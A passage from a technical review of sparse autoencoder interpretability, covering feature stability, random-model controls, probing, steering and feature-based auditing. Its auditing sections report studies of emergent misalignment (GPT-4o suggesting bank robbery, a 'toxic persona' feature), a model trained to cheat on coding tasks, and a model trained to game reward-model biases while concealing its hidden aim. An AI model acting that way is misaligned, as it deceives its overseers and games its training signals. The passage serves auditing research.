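$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

This has length one and a cosine of 0.6 with $t$. Random directions in Gemma's residual stream are almost at right angles to each other, so 0.6 is a very strong resemblance. The paper correctly calculates that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature is practically zero, but a feature may not need to be that close to be useful for editing.

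The paper's results with tighter limits support this reading. When the minimum cosine rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the highest possible cosine with $t$ fell from 0.6 to 0.44 and 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68, and to about 0.55 with the directions completely frozen. Editing seems to depend on learned directions, but a small learned component seems to be enough for a good score.

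If the ordinary and soft-frozen versions score the same, that is therefore better evidence against the measure than against the features. The researchers similarly describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Retraining should distinguish the two versions. Suppose two soft-frozen runs with different seeds both learn the same $t$ as well as they can. Their starting directions are almost at right angles, so the two learned features would have a cosine of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Nearly all of a soft-frozen dictionary would then count as unstable at the usual threshold of 0.7, while half of an ordinary TopK dictionary for GPT-2 was stable. This is a prediction from geometry, not a published result, but testing it would take little compute.

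Ordinary training may also leave some features near their starting points. In one JumpReLU run, most decoder directions had moved little after 10% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.82 and its final value was 0.86. If many of these directions stayed near their starting points, that would help explain why the seed matters so much.

### Dictionaries for untrained models

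Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so the SAE's dictionary for it should contain no learned concepts.

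In the largest model, feature labels had about the same fuzzing scores for the trained and untrained versions. The difference was clearer in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, using new noise each time a token occurred, and label scores fell almost to chance.

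The noise control suggests that the good labels come from features that respond to particular tokens. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "cat", which is very easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature fired on. This number increased in later layers of the trained models, while most features in the random models fired on only one or a few tokens. The average label score did not reflect this difference.

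A random network can also preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input is a weighted sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few non-zero entries. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of new directions weighted by the same few entries. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network even seemed to make its inputs sparser.

A comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling pipeline. This fits with the evidence on single tokens, since a pipeline that rewards easy labels will favour single tokens. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score cannot show that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs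 learn nothing from them.

Reproducibility again distinguished a trained model from a random one better than label scores did. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that labels could still score highly, but the share of stable features collapsed.

### A procedure for one cluster

The same ideas apply to a single cluster. Suppose a map of 16,384 features has a cluster of 20 that seems to be about cooking. Four checks would show how seriously to take it:

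| Check | If the cluster passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Its labels are more alike than those of a random group | The theme may be in the reader's imagination |
| Random directions | The clustering method does not produce such groups from noise | The method may have created the group |
| Another seed | The group, or at least its subspace, does not depend on one run | The group may be an accident of training |
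| Another corpus | The features belong together in more than one kind of text | The group may describe the original text |

**Shuffled labels.** Measure how similar the 20 labels are, for example by the average cosine of their text embeddings. Then draw many random groups of 20 features and measure the same thing. If $b$ out of $B$ random groups score at least as high as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about

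$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The random groups should have activation densities like the cluster's, because rare features may have similar labels for reasons unrelated to cooking. With 999 random groups, $p$ cannot fall below 0.001. If someone picked the cluster as the best of a thousand, chance alone would produce about one with a $p$ that low, so allowing for the choice takes about 20,000 random groups. A shared labelling error, like the one about angle brackets in Concept Explorer, would pass this check, so someone still needs to read the activating texts.

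To check clusters against chance, one can replace the decoder directions with random ones that have the same overall spread, rerun the clustering with the same settings, and compare how tight the clusters are. Random directions spread evenly over the whole space would make this test too easy to pass, because real directions vary more along some dimensions than others. For a cluster based on co-activation, one can instead shift each feature's record of activations by a random number of documents, which keeps its density but breaks its links with other features. Li and colleagues used shuffled labels and random directions to test their lobes, but a result for a whole partition doesn't validate each group in it.

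A stricter check repeats the analysis on a dictionary for an untrained copy of the model. If a similar cooking cluster appears there, it probably reflects which tokens occur in recipes rather than anything the model learned.

Researchers can train several more SAEs with different random seeds and look for each of the 20 features in every new dictionary. Five extra runs are enough to identify extreme reappearance rates. A feature with a true rate of 5% would be missing from all five 77% of the time, compared with 3% of the time for a feature with a rate of 50%. Five runs cannot reliably separate a rate of 75% from one of 95%. Each Gemma dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, so five would take about 60 hours.

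If the features reappear after retraining but fall into different clusters, only the grouping is unreliable. If they do not reappear, the next step is to measure how much of the new cooking cluster lies in the subspace of the old one. This test is much sharper for one cluster than for all the unstable features in a dictionary, because an unrelated direction would have only about 0.2% of its squared length in a five-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A high overlap would mean that the cluster is real as a group, but that its individual features are too unstable to support an argument.

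Researchers can test co-activation clusters by running the features on a different kind of text, such as conversations instead of web pages, and measuring co-activation again. Features that fire together only on recipe websites may share a page layout more than a subject. A feature that never fires on the new text remains untested. New text cannot change clusters based on feature directions, but it can show whether their labels still fit. Retraining the SAE on the new corpus would test those clusters too, but unless the seed stays the same, a different result could come from either the text or the seed.

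## Testing whether features explain what the model does

A feature can appear in every training run and have an accurate label, yet play no part in the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Suppose a feature fires on requests for help with a crime, and the model usually refuses such requests. The feature may detect harmful requests. It may also cause the refusals, account for them completely, or predict which new requests the model will refuse. These are four different claims, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the next.

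| Claim | Suitable test | Common way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The feature detects a concept | Compare its activations with labelled texts, including unfamiliar wording | It fires on a word that often accompanies the concept |
| The model uses the feature | Ablate or steer it, and check for side effects as well as the expected change | The model has the same information elsewhere |
| The named features explain the whole behaviour | Run the model with only those features, then with everything except them | Other features, or the SAE's error, do much of the work |
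| The explanation predicts new behaviour | Write down the model's answers to new prompts before running them | It fits only the prompts it came from |

Steering a group of features, as in the Dallas example, tests the second claim. Measuring faithfulness and completeness, as Arora and colleagues did for neurons, tests the third. The large comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods concern the first two claims.

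### Detecting known concepts

If SAE features match the model's concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and work better on unfamiliar text than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on those features. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

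Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of probe improved test scores. For each task, they chose a probe by its score on validation data, first from the ordinary probes alone and then with SAE probes included. This avoided the unfair advantage SAEs would have gained if the researchers had trained probes on many SAEs and reported the best test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement with very little training data or very unequal classes. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they also showed no advantage when some of the training labels were wrong.

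They also did worse than logistic regression on many of the eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. The label "mentions of living rooms" would therefore pass a detection test in English but wrongly imply that the feature tracks the concept across languages.

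An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this may be because the ordinary probes used for comparison were weak. In their own tests, SAE probes that used only the last token outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

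In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to practical safety work. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks (text added to get past a model's refusals). They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

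An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the entries in the activation vector, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those features did well on new examples of the same kind but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, though DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

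Sam Marks, who had worked on sparse feature circuits, objected to this reading in a discussion of the results. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. He sees the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a question about SAEs. A DeepMind researcher replied that such a large gap still suggests the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

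### What the reconstruction leaves out

Another of the DeepMind results avoids this objection, because it does not limit the probe to a few features. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction instead of the original activation, and it too did worse on unfamiliar data. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, a probe with weights $w$ gives the score

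$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

and a probe on the reconstruction loses the last term. Training makes $e$ small on average, but it does not keep $e$ away from directions that matter for a particular task. The fully trained Gemma 2 2B dictionary in the previous section had an explained variance of 0.85. In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, the missing 15% is as much variance as 346 average dimensions contain, which leaves plenty of room for a concept.

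The error also limits what an ablation can show, because the usual method leaves $e$ in place. Suppose a model's logit for refusing is 5 higher than its logit for complying, and that SAE features contribute 3 of this difference and the error contributes 2, with the contributions adding up. Ablating every feature would still leave refusing ahead by 2, even though the features supplied 60% of the original difference. A list of those features would leave the other 40% unexplained.

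A test of the third claim therefore has to remove the error as well as the unnamed features. Few explanations would pass this test at present. The GPT-4 dictionary made the model's predictions much worse even with all 16 million of its features, and an explanation limited to 20 features would make them worse still.

### Steering and its side effects

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which Rumbelow later tested regions, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts. The concepts came from SAE labels, which might be expected to favour SAEs. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers from the model to be steered. The detection tests also included difficult negative examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

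In the steering tests, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work a concept into the answer. GPT-4o mini, as judge, rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes it zero. The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

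| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
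| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction can detect a concept without giving control over it. Similarly, choosing SAE features by examples instead of labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The higher detection score means that the dictionary often had a better feature for a concept than the one with the matching label.

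Wu and colleagues also found that every method made the model worse at following instructions as steering got stronger. Steering changes everything that later layers read from the residual stream. If a later component reads the direction $v$, adding $c$ units of the feature's direction $d$ shifts what it reads by $c\,(v \cdot d)$. The cosine between two random directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.017, so adding 400 units shifts the reading along an unrelated direction by about 7. Steering causes thousands of these shifts at once, each small compared with the intended one.

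A later study changed the ranking for some features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled Gemma Scope features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they tested whether the feature firing on a large enough share of a post's tokens predicted the tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and features that a separate score suggested would affect the output, then took the 50 best matches per forum. They steered Gemma 2 9B at two layers with the matched features, choosing the steering strength separately for each feature.

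With labels from several of the forums, SAE features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though as a group they still did less well than prompting. Features with randomly chosen Neuronpedia labels did about as poorly as before. Removing the score for effects on output made only a modest difference, so much of the gain came from better matches between features and topics. The method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

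The comparison with LoRA needs some caution because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the labels' simplicity, so LoRA might have improved too. The study shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well and that labelled data can be used to find them, but not that a typical feature on a map would steer well.

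Their examples show the side effects. When an alcohol feature was raised, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. When a China feature was raised, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing sights in Beijing. The second answer got full marks for the concept and zero overall. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more suitable for checking a label than for use in a product.

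### Scores for comparing dictionaries

Most users will not run a new steering study before choosing a dictionary, so they depend on benchmarks. SAEBench, a public set of tests for comparing SAEs, measures reconstruction and L0. It also measures how well labels predict activations, how much absorption there is, how well a few features detect a concept, and whether changing features can affect one concept without affecting others.

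Better scores on these tests don't guarantee a more useful dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their probing experiments with eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024, using dictionaries from the SAEBench team. Newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about. In AxBench, a large improvement in detection came with no improvement in steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference in steering between dictionaries with high and low L0.

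Smith and colleagues point out that an average label score gives every feature the same weight, however often the feature fires. Suppose 9,900 features have good labels and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while 100 features have bad labels and each fires on 10%. The dictionary would look 99% interpretable, but about half of the active features on an average token would have bad labels. Smith and colleagues tried weighting each feature's score by how often the feature fires.

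A ranking of SAEs also doesn't show whether the best one is worth using. One of SAEBench's tests measures whether features can help remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. That test comes from a study in which, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, changing the relevant features worked less well than simpler methods. The previous section described partly random dictionaries that score close to fully trained ones, which is another reason to also test SAEs on the intended task.

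### Looking for unknown concepts

All the unfavourable comparisons begin with a concept that the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. A researcher can train a linear probe to detect sarcasm by supplying sarcastic texts, but must first think of checking for sarcasm. An SAE's dictionary provides a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick those that relate to the question.

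Their main example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. The method trains an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines' meanings, selects features that predict clicks, and labels them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. A person or a language model can then mark which headlines have that property and test the hypothesis without using the feature again. This step would show, for example, if the feature had missed half of the relevant headlines. According to Peng and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and raters found them more helpful.

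In work by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. Researchers would have been unlikely to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position, but finding the feature gave them a possible explanation to test with experiments.

The published results fit this distinction fairly well, but the advantage of SAEs in discovery also depends on which methods they are compared with. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 and fired mostly on punctuation. It led them to a flaw in the dataset, where ChatGPT's texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. However, an ordinary probe run over a large collection of text was also most active on punctuation and would have led them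 to the same flaw. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find formatting differences in their own data, but think they could have found them by other means with more time.

Explaining a model also differs from explaining a dataset. Anyone can check whether a headline mentions a protest by reading it. Whether Claude planned its rhyme is a causal question, and the feature's activation only suggests an answer, so Lindsey and colleagues ran interventions to check. A feature therefore has to meet fewer requirements at the start, when it is used for discovery, but an explanation of the model still has to pass the causal test. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the opposing view that the most important tasks, such as steering, involve known concepts.

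### Features that seemed to represent reasoning

A search for interesting features can produce plausible but wrong labels. Several research groups had looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features found this way respond to reasoning or to the phrases that usually accompany it.

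Their analysis, mentioned in the section on labels, suggests that a sparsity penalty favours the phrases. In their model, an activation on reasoning text has a fixed part for a cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the line of reasoning. Suppose the cue has strength 1 along its own direction, while the varied part is spread over 100 other directions, with normally distributed values of typical size 0.1. If the decoder directions are at right angles, the L1 penalty shrinks every value by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue's strength falls to 0.8, and a value in the varied part stays non-zero only if its size is more than 0.2, twice the typical size. On average, the SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and about 1% of the varied part's.

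For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary 64-token passages. This clearly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, including those with small effects. In the main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects.

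In a harder test, Gemini 3 Pro used the activating texts of each feature that passed to propose what pattern the feature detected, then tried to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that activated the feature to at least half its highest value on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of the reasoning that kept the activation below 5% of that value. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features in the main experiments and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

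According to Gemini's explanation, feature 1123 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B detects first-person accounts with words like "first", "next" and "effectively", whatever they describe. A reader could mislabel it "planning how to solve a problem", because it fired on a calculation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7, and on a plan for designing a user interface. But it also fired on a description of someone stocking an office break room with coffee beans, written with phrases like "I first comprehensively" and "next, I thoroughly", and it did not fire on a plain version of the sticker calculation.

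This is strong evidence against the label, although some of the paraphrases are debatable. One replaced a passage about thinking through recent progress in AI with a plain statement of current trends. A reasoning feature might reasonably not activate on that statement, which contains little reasoning. The procedure also stops once it has three successful counterexamples of each kind, so, like other tests on close negatives, it cannot measure how often a label fails in ordinary text. Running the procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as the Arabic script feature, would show how easily it rejects a good label.

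Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. A model could still represent reasoning across many features, or in a form that an SAE cannot capture. They also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top candidate reasoning features, at twice the feature's highest activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% respectively. Their summary describes the changes on their benchmarks as minimal, but the first two of these drops are large. The drops don't show that the features represent reasoning, because such strong steering can disrupt many other things.

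### Predicting effects from connections

The texts that activate a feature predict its effect poorly, and steering every feature would take a lot of compute, so two groups have tried to estimate the effect from the model's weights. Liu and Deng make their estimates without any text. They use the logit lens to find the words a feature should promote, and multiply its encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to find the words that should activate it. They also calculate how the feature's decoder direction would change the next layer's attention.

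Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its ten top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. When they applied this test to the words each feature promotes, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed, with the highest rates in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last. These percentages depend on thresholds set by hand, but the pattern across layers changed little when Liu and Deng varied the thresholds. A feature that fails the test may still have a role, such as directing attention to a particular place.

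To check the estimates, they ablated 100 semantic features per layer, each on the prompt that activated it most. For comparison, they ablated other features that fired on the same token and had decoder directions of similar length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its top predicted token more than ablating the comparison feature did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features.

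Part of this success is built into the method. The prediction uses the feature's logit-lens value for a token, and ablating the feature directly removes its activation times that same value from the token's score, apart from normalisation. The experiment shows that later layers usually don't cancel this effect, but not that the token was a likely answer or that removing the feature would change the model's output. A similar test for attention compared features expected to affect it with other features, and the expected ones again had far larger effects.

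In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner looked at each feature's connections to later features instead. They started with a question about the colour of grass, which activated two features with almost identical dashboards. Both features fired on the word "green" and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer from green to red, but inhibiting the other had no effect.

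The two features' connections explained the difference. The first feature led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second led to features for hex codes, which represent colours as numbers in web design. If that was its role, inhibiting it should affect the answer to a question about the hex code for green. When Goel and colleagues tried this, the model gave the code for blue instead of the code for green. This is a small test of the fourth claim, because they used the explanation to choose a new prompt where the feature should affect the answer.

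They then tried the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to have this effect. A ranking scored 0 if the right feature came first and 1 if it came last, so random rankings would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
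|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ordinary dashboard was barely better than guessing on these deliberately difficult groups. Connections helped only modestly. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature at an average rank of 2.4, compared with 3 for a random order. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only ten groups.

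## Using feature maps to audit a model

Auditors search a model for unwanted behaviour and its cause, and may not know in advance what they will find. They may begin with a few strange transcripts and a dictionary of a million features, any of which could help explain the transcripts, whereas the researchers in the "green" experiment began with one question and two features.

### From transcripts to a hypothesis

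An audit based on features has five steps:

1. Collect transcripts in which the model did something suspicious, and ordinary transcripts of similar length and subject. Alternatively, run the same prompts through the model before and after a stage of training.
2. For each feature, subtract its average activation in the ordinary set from its average in the suspicious set. Rank the features by the difference.
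3. Read the texts that activate the leading features, taking similar features together.
4. Write down a hypothesis about why the model behaves as it does.
5. Test the hypothesis on something other than the activations that suggested it, such as the training data, the model's answers to new prompts, or an intervention.

A map is most useful in the third step, because feature splitting can hide a difference. Suppose a wide dictionary has ten narrow features for kinds of deception. Each fires in a different tenth of the suspicious transcripts and never in the ordinary ones. No single feature stands out much, but their sum separates the two sets perfectly. The auditor has to fix the clusters before looking at the ranking, because someone who picks a group of features afterwards can fit almost any set of transcripts. Published audits mostly rank or search single features, so nobody yet knows how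 much clusters would help.

### A million comparisons

Some features will differ between the two sets by chance. If none of a million features were connected with the behaviour, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still pick out about 50,000 of them. Keeping the chance of even one false positive to 5% requires a p-value below $0.05/10^6 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ for each feature.

A handful of transcripts cannot meet that threshold. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 transcripts into two groups of ten. An unrelated feature therefore has a 1 in 184,756 chance of being more active in all ten suspicious transcripts than in any of the ten ordinary ones. Among a million independent features, the expected number that separate the sets perfectly by luck is

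$$\frac{10^6}{184{,}756} \approx 5.4$$

With 15 transcripts of each kind, it falls to about 0.006. Real features are often inactive and tend to fire together, so the exact numbers would differ, but an auditor with few transcripts should expect some features to look meaningful by chance.

An easier solution is to rank the features on some of the transcripts and test only the top 20 on the rest. The significance threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025. A feature that perfectly separates six new suspicious transcripts from six new ordinary ones meets it, because an unrelated feature would do so only once in 924 times. Neighbours on a map do not count as separate confirmations, because near-duplicates share the same chance results. A feature that passes can still have a misleading label or disappear after retraining, so it needs the earlier checks as well.

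### Persona features

OpenAI carried out the whole procedure in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

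The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activation rose, averaged over nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

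The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others concern sarcasm or satire. Raising the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is important because the researchers had selected the features for their ability to cause misalignment when raised.

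Ranking features by increase in activation would not have been enough on its own to find these ten. They ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd, so an auditor who read only the top nine would have missed them all.

The decoder directions of these features were more alike than those of random features, so a map might well place several of them close together. A single label for the group would hide differences in their effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

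Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Evidence from outside the SAE also fits this explanation. When the researchers rewarded a version of the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

They also tested the toxic persona feature as an early warning by fine-tuning models on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. With only 5% bad data, the misalignment score was still zero, but the feature was already substantially more active. In those models, its activity was evidence of bad training data rather than of a known fault in behaviour. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks is a better example of the feature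 indicating a behavioural fault. It also scored zero on the main test and had a more active toxic persona feature, but other tests found more deception.

The researchers acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. They already knew the behaviour, had prompts that produced it, and compared two versions of a model separated by only brief training. In a more realistic variant, they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, few enough for a person to read. They did not test whether an auditor could then confirm the features' effects without knowing which behaviour to look for.

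Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in small models, some with only half a billion parameters. This confirms the behaviour but not the findings about features. To replicate those, researchers would have to find a persona feature in a dictionary for an open-weight model and repeat the steering in both directions.

### A model with a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Sam Marks and co-authors in March 2025, describes a test closer to a real audit. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then had four teams who weren't told the aim investigate the model. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included SAE features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find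 the aim.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from the reward model, a second network that rates a model's answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a bias for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal the reason. An auditor therefore has to find what connects dozens of quirks, rather than just notice one of them.

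Because the successful teams could search the training data, their success does not show that features were necessary. In a later experiment, AI agents given the task could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the first SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

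### Descriptions instead of a fixed list

Their own method, the Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA), replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, $V$, reads a single activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared error

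$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

An SAE can describe an activation only with the features in its dictionary, while an NLA can in principle name anything that fits into a few sentences. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty that keeps the descriptions close to normal writing. The finished NLAs had an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, so the two models had probably not developed a secret code.

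NLAs often invent details. One NLA named a historical source that did not appear in the text it was describing, which was about Korean royal records. NLAs' claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than their claims about specifics, and claims that recur on neighbouring tokens are more often true.

Researchers used an NLA to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it answered a prompt containing the word "vodka" in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They found such examples in the data, so their conclusion did not depend on trusting the NLA.

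Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then compared NLAs and SAEs on the model with the hidden aim. They trained both on general text, at the same layer. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it found that the model had learned that its quirks were documented biases of reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Adding the SAE | Adding the NLA |
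|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable improvement | Could find the cause |
| Original training text only | No reliable improvement | No benefit, because search alone worked well |
| All stages of training | No reliable improvement | Higher success rate |

The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA sometimes named the invented Oxford study. The agents also did better with only the original training text than with all the data, because when they had everything, they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause. Searching the right part of the data mattered as much as having a tool to interpret activations.

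The NLA had an advantage in the comparison because it started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so its weights already held some knowledge of the synthetic documents. An auditor of a real model could start the same way, so the advantage is legitimate, but the NLA may have added knowledge that was not in the activation. The choice of layer also mattered. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias at the chosen layer, and NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the quirks with their cause, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

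SAEs still require much less compute than NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. An SAE needs little more than one matrix multiplication per token, which makes it practical to scan many transcripts for features chosen in advance.

### Features in system cards

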